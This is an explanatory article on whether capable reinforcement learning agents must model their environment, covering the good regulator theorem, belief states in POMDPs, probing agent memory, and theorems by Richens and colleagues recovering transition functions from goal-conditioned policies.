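# Do Capable Agents Have to Model Their World? Testing Good-Regulator Claims by Probing Reinforcement Learning Agents

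## Background: agents, hidden state, belief and probes

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby proved it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). People now usually quote it loosely, as the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. Researchers can test this loose form on reinforcement learning agents. They train an agent on a task using only a score as feedback, then search the numbers inside it for a description of the world it acts in. People cite the results both for and against the theorem.

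### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image or a list of sensor readings, and chooses an *action*. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a *reward*, a single number that scores what just happened. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from the information it has. Control theorists call the agent the controller and the environment the plant, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

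Reward scores a single step, so an agent that maximised only its next reward would do badly on tasks where the reward comes late. Most algorithms therefore work with *value*, the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation onwards. They usually multiply a reward by a *discount factor* slightly below 1 for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the shorter route has the higher value. One way to evaluate a trained agent is by its *regret*, which is how far its performance falls short of the best possible.

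In *model-based* training, an agent has a component that learns to predict how the environment will respond to an action, and the agent uses the predictions to plan ahead or generate extra practice. *Model-free* training has no such component. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes model-free algorithms as searching for the best policy by trial and error, without trying to learn a model of the environment.

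Q-learning, a common model-free method, trains a network only to estimate the value of each action in the agent's current situation. After the agent acts, collects a reward and lands in a new situation, the network estimates the action values there. The training rule compares the old estimate for the action taken with the reward plus the discounted best new estimate, and adjusts the network slightly to shrink the gap. If training goes well, the estimates end up close to the true values, and the agent can take the action with the highest one. The rule has no term for predicting the next observation or recording where anything is.

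"Model-free" describes how a network is trained. A network trained this way might still learn something that works like a model, if having one helps it collect reward.

### When the agent cannot see everything

The *state* of an environment is the set of facts that, together with the next action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. A thrown ball's state includes its speed and direction as well as its position, because all three affect where it goes next. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

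A task is *partially observable* when the agent's present observation does not reveal the whole state. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Noughts and crosses is fully observable, because the board shows the whole state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a partially observable example, a robot in an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn or fails to move, and its sensors sometimes report a T-junction as an L-junction. It may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor without knowing whether the floor is the fourth or the seventh.

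An agent without memory has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues note that such agents tend to get trapped in loops, and that adding some randomness to their choices helps only somewhat. To do well, an agent has to combine its current observation with its earlier observations and actions.

Designers commonly give an agent memory by using a *recurrent* network, which carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. At every step the network computes a new vector from the old vector, the last action and the new observation, then uses it to choose the next action. Engineers often call this vector the network's "hidden state", but "memory" is a safer term because the environment has a hidden state too. A purely recurrent agent can retain information about its past only through this vector, so researchers look there for a model of the world.

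### Belief, with numbers

In theory, an ideal agent could remember only its *belief state*, the probability distribution over states given everything it has observed and done so far, and still earn as much reward as possible. The belief state is therefore a *sufficient statistic* for this purpose, meaning a summary of the history that loses nothing the agent needs. A single best guess would not be enough. A robot that is 51% sure which floor it is on should look for a sign, while one that is 99% sure should get on with its errand, even if both have the same best guess.

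Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate belief with a game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. If the tiger is on the left, a growl from the left had probability 0.85; if it is on the right, 0.15. Multiply each by the starting belief of 0.5 and rescale so that the two results sum to 1:

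0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

A second growl from the left starts from the new belief:

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

| What the agent has heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | −45 |
| One growl, left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two growls, both left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
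| One growl left, one right | 0.50 | −45 |

After one growl from the left, the best guess is that the tiger is behind the left door. But opening the right door would lose 6.5 on average, while listening again loses only 1. After a second growl from the left, opening the right door is the better choice.

Listening does not move the tiger, so this example needs only half of the updating rule. When an action can change the state, the agent must first pass its old belief through the transition function, then weigh the result by the new observation. Kaelbling and colleagues show the full rule on a row of four squares. A star marks the third square, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move off either end of the row leaves the agent where it is. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three plain squares.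 It moves east and sees no star, so its belief over the four squares, from west to east, becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again and sees no star, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Although the two observations were identical, the agent can now infer that it is probably at the east end, because a move from the second square would most likely have landed it on the star.

That inference requires knowing what a move east does. An agent that computes its belief by the rule therefore needs the transition function and the probability of each observation in each state. In most realistic tasks, though, the exact computation is infeasible (Murphy calls it "wildly intractable").

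An agent can also act perfectly without computing any probabilities. For the tiger game, Kaelbling and colleagues derive a controller that only keeps a tally. It listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door, so the tally never takes more than five values. If listening is right only 65% of the time instead of 85%, the same method gives a controller that waits for a lead of five. The tally contains no transition function, but it determines the belief exactly. At 85% accuracy, a lead of one always means a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on that side, and a lead of two means about 0.97, so an outsider who knows how reliable the growls are could work out the belief from the tally. Whether the tally is a model of the tiger depends on what one requires of a model, and much of the argument over trained agents is this same question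 about a larger network.

A belief can also be represented by a set of weighted samples. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) does this for the tiger game, with some samples standing for "tiger left" and the others for "tiger right". After one growl, the weights of the two groups total roughly 0.85 and 0.15.

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) gives a reason to expect a network trained only on reward to represent belief. In a partially observable task, the value of an action depends on the agent's history only through the belief, so a network that tracked belief would have all the information it needs to estimate values. Belief can also be updated step by step from the old belief, the last action and the new observation, much as a recurrent network updates its memory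 from its old memory and the same two inputs. It is therefore sensible to look for belief in the network, but training may not produce it in full, because a task may reward only a few of the distinctions that the full belief contains.

### Reading the memory with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor that reads a variable out of a trained agent. The researcher freezes the agent's weights and runs it through many episodes, which are complete attempts at the task. At each step the researcher records the agent's activations (the numbers its network produces, including the memory vector) and the true state, which is available from the simulator even when it is hidden from the agent. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the true state from the activations and scores it on episodes not used in training. Researchers hold out whole episodes because neighbouring steps are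 often nearly identical, so a probe could score well on a step merely by having trained on the steps on either side. They keep the probe small because a powerful one might compute the variable itself from raw observations stored in the memory. They call a variable *decodable* when a stated probe predicts it better than stated baselines, so the result can depend on the choice of baselines.

The tiger game shows why raw accuracy figures need careful interpretation. After one growl, no probe can identify the tiger's door more than 85% of the time, however good the agent's memory, because the agent has no better information. After two growls the ceiling is still 85%. The growls agree in 74.5% of cases, and then the best guess is right 97% of the time. In the remaining cases they cancel out, and any guess is right half the time. The second growl helps by separating the near-certain cases from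 those where both doors are equally likely. A probe trained to read the belief could detect this difference, but a probe scored only on identifying the right door would miss it.

As an alternative to probing, Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the *mutual information* between the network's memory and the correct belief, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information can capture a dependence of any form. A successful probe shows something narrower and often more informative, that a simple model can recover the variable from the memory.

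### Why probing looks like a test

The popular form of the good regulator claim goes slightly further than the title of the original paper. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* states that a good regulator must be "(contain)" a model of its system. Containing a model is a stronger requirement, because a regulator can be a model in the sense that its behaviour corresponds to the system's, without any part of it representing the system. The theorem covers less than either wording suggests. It concerns only the simplest of the best possible regulators, and it counts any mapping from the system's events to the regulator's as a model.

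Conant and Ashby nevertheless drew the bold conclusion that successful regulation implies a sufficiently similar model, "whether it was done explicitly, or simply developed as the regulator was improved". If we replace "improved" with "trained on reward", this becomes a prediction about model-free agents. Such an agent is not explicitly trained to model anything, so a model found inside it would have developed in the way they described. They also hoped researchers could use the proof to decide what to look for in the brain. An artificial network is far easier to search, because the experimenter can record every activation, knows the true state at every step and can run the same episode again.

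"Model" has no settled meaning here. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term *world model* is applied to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. It defines a world model broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. A stricter definition is more useful for the good regulator claim: a world model is an approximation of the transition function, which gives the likely results of actions. An agent whose memory reveals only the present state has a *state representation*. Most probes test only for this kind of knowledge, such as where the tiger is, and not for knowledge of what will happen after a door opens.

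Any number of capable agents with world models would not prove that a capable agent must have one, but a single capable agent without one would refute the claim in its general form. Absence is hard to establish, however, because a probe can miss information that is present in a form it cannot read. Finding the state inside an agent that observes all of it shows very little, since the agent may simply pass it along. Information may also sit in an agent's memory without influencing any action. Which findings, then, bear on the claim that a capable controller must contain a model of what it controls, and how strongly?

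## What the good regulator theorem and belief-state sufficiency prove

At least five versions of the good regulator claim exist, and they differ greatly in strength. How strongly a finding bears on the claim therefore depends on the version.

- Claim 1: a designer can build an optimal controller on a model of the environment, or on a belief state.
- Claim 2: an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model.
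- Claim 3: the policy of an agent that is competent at many goals determines the environment's transition function.
- Claim 4: a competent agent's memory must keep apart the histories that its tasks require it to keep apart.
- Claim 5: the agent holds a decodable model of its environment and uses it to choose actions.

People who quote the theorem usually mean something like Claim 5. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, credit Conant and Ashby with the view that a good regulator "must contain a good approximation of that system". The 1970 proof establishes far less. It is closest to Claim 1, and only for a controller that can already see the state. Claims 3 and 4 rest mostly on newer theorems that start from an agent's regret.

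### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby work with three variables. S is what happens in the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. At an airport, S would include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, R would be the events in the control tower, and Z would be everything that might happen at the airport, good or bad. Each value of S has a fixed probability. A regulator is in effect a table that gives the probability of each response for every value of S.

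To score a regulator they use the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy H(Z) is zero if the same outcome always occurs and largest if all outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. Entropy applies even to outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But a constant outcome minimizes entropy whether or not it is desirable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 explainer, repeats the example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F with near certainty, which makes it an excellent regulator by this measure. An agent trained on reward is instead judged by how much reward it obtains.

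To prove the theorem, suppose that for some value of S the regulator sometimes picks a response leading to one outcome and sometimes a response leading to another. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. In the explainer's example, S has three equally likely values, and for one of them the regulator chooses between two responses with equal probability. One outcome then occurs with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

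So under an optimal regulator each value of S leads to a single outcome. Several responses may lead to that outcome, and the regulator may choose among them at random. The second step removes this randomness by fixing one response for each value of S, which does not raise the entropy of the outcomes. R is then a deterministic function of S, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They accept that an optimal regulator that keeps the randomness is not a model in this sense, and call it unnecessarily complex.

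Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that he had perhaps never seen a mathematics paper with a more misleading title and summary than the original paper. His main complaint is that the proof gives the regulator the state as its input, so it is unsurprising that the response depends only on the state. The proof adds only that the regulator does not need to randomize.

Another limitation is that the theorem makes R recoverable from S, whereas reading the system off the regulator requires S to be recoverable from R. The function may map many states, or even all of them, to the same response. If the outcome depended only on R, a regulator that always gave the same response would be optimal and would count as a model of the system while carrying no information about it. Since the theorem concerns only the regulator's responses, it implies nothing about what happens between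 input and output. The theorem also has no transition function, because S in the proof is a single draw with no next state.

Conant and Ashby considered possible models ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and found no natural boundary between models and non-models. They remarked that one could seemingly make almost any assertion true, including their title, "simply by adjusting the definitions". In their abstract, they claim that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which ordinarily means a one-to-one match, but they prove only that there is a mapping, which need not be one-to-one.

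The theorem is also hard to apply to feedback controllers. One commenter on the 2024 explainer objected that an ordinary thermostat measures Z, the room temperature, and never S, the weather outside, so the theorem does not apply to it or to any other controller that senses what it controls. The explainer's author answered that one can unroll the loop into a chain of single steps. The commenter replied that even then each response depends on an earlier outcome, with no arrow from S to R. Conant and Ashby recognized the distinction, but held that their theorem still covers a regulator that acts on errors, even though such a regulator can never bring the entropy to zero. Reinforcement learning agents are feedback controllers, and a one-shot table from S to R omits the effect of each action on the state they face next.

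### A perfect regulator that knows half the state

Let S be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, let R be any of the same four numbers, and let the outcome be Z = (S + R) mod 2, which is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The following three regulators hold Z at 0 for every value of S, so each has zero outcome entropy.

| S | R = S mod 2 | R = S | R by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 2 |
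| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 or 3 |

The theorem sets aside the coin-tosser and accepts the other two. Both are deterministic, which is all that "simplest" means in the proof, yet R = S carries both bits of information about the system and R = S mod 2 carries only one, whether S is odd or even. (A regulator that held Z at 1 would do equally well. Conant and Ashby avoid such ties by assuming that every optimal regulator produces the same distribution of outcomes, which simplifies the proof without changing much.)

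Suppose that the regulator observes S once and stores only R = S mod 2. A probe that tries to decode S from R can narrow four values to two but must then guess, so even the best probe is right only 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher might report a weak or partial model, although the regulator is perfect and the task never uses the missing bit. A probe for whether S is odd or even would score 100%. If the regulator instead stored all of S, it would perform equally well, and a probe could decode the whole state with 100% accuracy.

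In this task, Z stays constant only if R tracks whether S is odd or even, so a probe of any perfect regulator's response must score at least 50%. This minimum depends on the outcome function, and Conant and Ashby's theorem gives no general way to find it.

### Belief is enough

For partially observable tasks, the standard theory replaces S with the belief state. Åström proved an early version in 1965, Smallwood and Sondik worked out the structure of the solution in 1973, and Kaelbling and colleagues wrote the account AI researchers now usually cite.

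The argument works backwards from the last decision. At that point, an action's expected reward is the average of its rewards across states, weighted by the probability of each state, so it depends on the agent's history only through the belief. With two decisions left, the agent also has to consider what it may observe next and what it will then believe. The current belief and the chosen action determine the probability of each observation, and together with the observation they determine the next belief. The highest achievable expected total reward therefore also depends on the history only through the belief, and the same reasoning extends to any number of remaining decisions. So some optimal policy takes the belief as its only input.

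This is Claim 1. It is a one-way implication, so we can't infer from it that an agent that performs well is tracking its belief state.

The tiger game with a single decision left shows the gap. Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 110p − 100, opening the left-hand door 10 − 110p, and listening −1. The best choice is to open the right-hand door if p is above 0.9, open the left-hand door if p is below 0.1, and listen otherwise. An agent that remembered only which of these three ranges its belief fell in would lose no expected reward, and a probe of its memory could not distinguish p = 0.97 from p = 0.995. More generally, Smallwood and Sondik showed that for any finite number of remaining decisions, the best achievable value is the upper edge of a set of straight lines (or flat planes, with more states), each of which belongs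 to one plan of action. An agent that knows which plan to follow, and where it is in the plan, can forget the exact probabilities.

At the other extreme, an agent could store every observation and action unprocessed and still act optimally, given a good enough rule for choosing actions from that history. Someone who knew the environment could calculate the belief from this memory, but the agent would never have to. Looking for a belief in a capable agent therefore can't confirm or refute Claim 1.

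### When a memory has to hold the belief

Wentworth's post then repairs the theorem, turning sufficiency into necessity under stated conditions. It first replaces entropy with expected utility and gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state S. For each observation, the regulator picks the response with the highest expected utility. This calculation uses X only through the posterior, the probability distribution over S given X, so two observations with the same posterior call for the same response. This result is belief-state sufficiency for a single decision. It makes the regulator equivalent to one that computes the posterior, but doesn't show whether the regulator actually computes it.

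He then adds a bottleneck. The regulator sees X, writes a summary M, and loses access to X. A second signal, Y, then reveals which of several games the regulator is playing, and the regulator must choose R from M and Y alone.

For example, suppose S is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and X reveals it exactly. Y then announces one of two games. In the first, the agent must report whether S is odd, and in the second, whether S is at least 2. An agent whose summary M records only whether S is odd wins the first game every time but the second only half the time. To be sure of winning whichever game Y announces, the agent needs both bits in M, and a good enough probe of M would then recover S every time.

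Wentworth's general argument has two halves. If two observations lead to different posteriors, and at least one game exists in which the best play differs between them, then an optimal regulator must act differently after the two observations in that game. It can only do so if M differs. In the other direction, if two observations lead to the same posterior, the best play is the same in every game, so a summary that wastes no space will not distinguish them. Together these make M equivalent to the posterior, in the sense that each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other. The conditions are:

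1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
2. Information arrives at more than one time, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
3. The regulator keeps as little information as optimal play allows.
4. For any two observations that lead to different posteriors, the later signal can pick a game in which the best play differs.

Few trained agents meet the third condition, since ordinary reward gives them no incentive to keep their memories small. But the first half of the argument does not use this condition, so without it the memory must still separate different posteriors, though it may hold other information as well.

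The fourth condition is harder to drop, because it makes the agent store the information. In the tiger game with one decision left, beliefs of 0.97 and 0.995 call for the same action. An optimal agent would have to distinguish them only if the later signal could change the stakes, for instance by raising the penalty for meeting the tiger from 100 to 1,090, which moves the threshold for opening the door from 0.9 to 0.99. Most tasks offer no such variety, but they may still force an agent to remember the distinctions that affect its choices, which is the idea behind Claim 4.

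Even with all four conditions, equivalence guarantees only that different posteriors have different codes. The posterior may be arbitrarily hard to decode, so a small probe could fail to recover it from a memory that holds it perfectly.

One commenter on the post thought that using entropy as the measure was a worse fault than Wentworth allowed, since a regulator could minimise it by letting the streets reliably fill with garbage. Others answered that "good" in this literature means good at keeping things regular, and that a problem about utility can often be recast as one about entropy. Another commenter argued that M alone does not store the posterior, because meaningfully different systems can lead to the same optimal summary. Recovering the regulator's beliefs requires both M and its strategies, so this commenter thought it fairer to attribute the model to the whole agent. A sympathetic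 commenter conceded that a neural network's training data might never be varied enough to make every difference in the posterior matter, and expected networks to store whatever had affected performance so far. Wentworth broadly agreed, and added that applying the theorem to a particular network would take some care in deciding which parts count as the system, the summary and the two signals.

### Necessity in control theory and in program length

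Control theorists have their own necessity result, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. It is often quoted as the rule that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment, though the explainer *The Internal Model Principle* says that "every word needs a footnote" in that sentence. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) supplies several of the qualifications. The classical result covers linear systems whose properties do not change over time. If a controller cancels a given class of disturbances perfectly in the long run, and still does so when the system differs slightly from its specification, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. For a constant disturbance, the copy is an integrator, a component that adds up past errors and holds its value once the error is zero. An on/off thermostat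 has no integrator, and the temperature cycles around the target without settling. The principle does not require a comparable copy of the room or the heater. It also has no equally general counterpart for nonlinear systems, which include nearly every agent in the probing literature.

Ruffini's own theorem drops linearity and changes what "model" means. He treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs, and calls the regulator good if the shortest program that prints the world's output is shorter with the regulator on than with it off. The regulator contains a model if knowing its program shortens the description of the world's program. Ruffini proves that as the gap between "on" and "off" grows, it becomes less probable that the two programs share little information, by roughly a factor of two for each bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap. These probabilities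 come from a prior that favours short programs, and gradient descent does not draw networks from that prior. The length of the shortest program is also uncomputable, so in practice one would have to approximate it with an ordinary compressor. By Ruffini's definition even the on/off thermostat has a model, and he does not claim that a good regulator contains a replica of the world.

### Reading beliefs into any regulator

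Artificial life researchers have built many robots and simulated creatures that do their jobs with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers these agents too. The theorem needs almost no assumptions because it treats the model as part of an observer's description of the agent.

Their agent has an internal state, which fixes its action, and a rule for updating that state after each sensor reading. An observer picks a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of combinations in the good set is closed, meaning that the agent and environment never leave the collection once they are in it. This collection gives each internal state a belief, which is the set of environment states that occur alongside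 it, without probabilities.

Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, ON and OFF. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the heating is on and falls by one when it is off. The sensor reports "too cold" at 19 degrees, which switches the thermostat on, "too warm" at 21, which switches it off, and nothing at 20. If the room starts at 19 with the heating on, its temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and back to 19, and the cycle repeats. The thermostat is ON only at 19 or 20 and OFF only at 20 or 21, so an observer can say that in state ON it believes the temperature is 19 or 20.

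The thermostat also updates these beliefs consistently. If it starts with the belief "19 or 20", one step of heating brings the temperature to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reports "too warm", the temperature must be 21, and the thermostat moves to OFF, where its belief is "20 or 21". If the sensor reports nothing, the temperature must be 20, and the thermostat stays in ON with the belief "19 or 20". Both resulting beliefs are vaguer than the evidence allows but still true, and Virgo and colleagues permit such forgetting. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as holding beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and acting so that by its own beliefs its goal stays satisfied.

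In Claim 2, the observer supplies the boundary between agent and environment, the goal, the closed collection, and the transition function in the updating rule, which the thermostat never uses. Different choices of closed collection give different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues argue that the patterns which make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, but their theorem permits the interpretation without requiring it. Their extreme case is a doorstop, which has one internal state, so its belief never changes. Under the theorem it still counts as having a model of the door, though they call that model trivial. At the other extreme is a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model. Their proof covers deterministic systems in discrete time, and they do not find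 the extension to random systems obvious.

No probing result could contradict a theorem of this kind, because the theorem holds even for a successful agent in which probes find nothing. The thermostat is nearly such an agent. The temperature is 20 for half of its cycle, so always guessing 20 is right half of the time. A probe that reads the thermostat's one bit of memory can do no better, because 19 and 20 are equally likely when the bit is ON, and 20 and 21 are equally likely when it is OFF. Judged by accuracy, the temperature is not decodable from the bit. Yet the bit does carry information, as the second growl did in the tiger game, because the room is never at 21 when the bit is ON.

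## When competence at many goals does force a model

A thermostat can keep a room near 20 degrees with one bit of memory because it pursues only one target. An observer can learn much more about the environment from a controller that can reach many different outcomes on request, since each request it handles well rules out some of the ways the environment might work. The theorems behind Claims 3 and 4 use this idea to prove what an agent's policy or memory must contain.

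### The assumptions

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition function never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and receives a goal instead of a reward. Its policy deterministically maps the goal and the history so far to an action. Such an agent is called *goal-conditioned*.

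A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal may also include several alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. In one example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

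The failure rate δ, a form of regret, measures an agent's competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would achieve some goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The measure doesn't depend on anything else about the agent, including its architecture and training.

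### How a choice becomes a bet

Take a robot in a row of squares that can see where it is. In a certain square, a move east succeeds with probability 0.9, but an outside observer does not know this number and can only watch what the robot does. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives:

- press button A now, then try the eastward move ten times from that square and succeed at most k times, or
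- press button B now, then try the move ten times and succeed more than k times.

The robot has no deadline and can always return to the square to try again, so its chance of success depends only on which button it presses and the probability that the move works. Its first press is a bet, because it commits the robot to one alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better button |
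|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | B |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | B |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | A |

As the observer raises k, a competent robot switches from B to A at k = 9. Dividing 9 by the ten attempts gives the correct probability, 0.9. A robot with δ = 0.1 must also switch at k = 9, because at both k = 8 and k = 9 the worse button's chance of success is much less than nine tenths of the better one's. With δ = 0.5 the robot may still press B at k = 9, and the observer would then estimate the probability as 1. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

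In general, the switching point lies near the median number of successes, and the failure rate limits how far from the median it can be. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, since each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first press takes one. Writing P for the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| P | δ | Depth n | Attempts | Largest possible error |
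|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 50 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 500 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 50 | 0.015 |

At depth 11 the guarantee is weak, because a policy could be consistent with any value from 0.26 to 0.74. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 determines the probability about as closely as a much better agent does at depth 101. In the last row, the possible error of 0.015 exceeds the rare event's probability, so the agent may behave as if the event never happened.

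The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only the either-or goals. The conclusion concerns what someone could work out from the policy, and Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model, for planning or anything else.

### Recovering a transition function from choices

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated every transition probability from the agents' choices alone.

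They used a simpler kind of either-or goal, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. If an optimal agent chooses to attempt one success over three failures in a row, but two failures in a row over one success, then the probability of success, P, is at least (1 − P)³ and at most (1 − P)², so it lies between 0.32 and 0.38. Longer runs narrow the range. The mean errors were as follows.

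| Greatest depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of about 50, harder questions barely reduced the error. The remaining error is roughly what the agents' limited experience would produce. 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs give roughly 100 tries per pair, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average. The method seems to have returned the agents' own estimates, including their mistakes.

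Each of these model-based agents estimated the transition function from its experience and planned with the estimate. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. It gives no evidence that training on reward produces a model, which is the question for model-free agents.

At every depth, every agent in the experiment failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing. The model could still be recovered because the agents' average regret was low.

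If we assume only that an agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, which could be false, the same procedure recovers that model. Richens and colleagues contrast their main theorem, which ties the recovered model to the real environment, with the older *representation theorems* of decision theory, such as Savage's, which fit beliefs and preferences to any sufficiently consistent chooser. One may be able to fit beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so a fit doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. These older results are therefore close to Claim 2.

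### Immediate goals determine nothing

The bound gives no information at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better for agents with only immediate goals. Suppose an agent acts optimally whenever its goal is to be in one of some set of states right after its first action. It only needs to know which action gives the best chance of success. If it prefers action A to action B, the chances might be 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.02 and 0.01. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. So even a policy that is perfect for immediate goals puts no limit on any single transition probability.

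The kind of competence matters as well as the depth. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Handling new goals in an unchanging environment requires less causal knowledge. If the state has two variables, the transition function usually doesn't determine which one influences the other within a step, and an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing.

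### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

Most trained agents randomise their actions, and many cannot see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If an agent randomises, the observer looks at which button it is more likely to press. The result needs δ below one half, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin on every either-or goal and still meet its target. The guarantee is also looser than for a deterministic agent. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error could be as large as 0.12, compared with 0.075.

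The extension to partial observability holds even when every state looks identical to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. The goals still refer to the true states, and without a deadline the agent can achieve them by wandering at random until it has made enough attempts. Only the first press requires knowledge, and for that the agent needs to know how likely the transition is but not its own location. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. When all states look alike, the best policy for such goals does not depend on the transition function.

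Probing such an agent's memory for its location would reveal nothing, even though its policy determines the environment's transition function. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an agent's memory to track the hidden state in a partially observable task.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must handle. The original proof uses goals with a very large number of alternatives, one for each order in which the successes could come. Cifuentes instead compares a run of successes with a run of failures, which takes only two alternatives. For deterministic agents with δ below one half, the error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original 1/√n.

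### Average regret

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average. The agent may randomise and fail badly at some goals, provided its average regret over the either-or goals is low. The estimate comes from adding up how often the agent bets on "more than k" as k rises.

One term in Nayebi's bound on the average error shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the other does not and is always larger than the average regret. For an agent with 5% average regret, the bound therefore stays above 0.05 however many attempts the goals involve. The average error is taken over every combination of state, action and next state, including impossible ones. In an environment with 20 states, the true probabilities average 1/20, so a model that gives every transition zero probability also has an average error of 0.05. An agent that knew nothing and always bet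 on "at most k" would have an average regret of about 5%. For large environments, the theorem is therefore useful only when the average regret is very small or the evaluation concentrates on transitions that actually occur.

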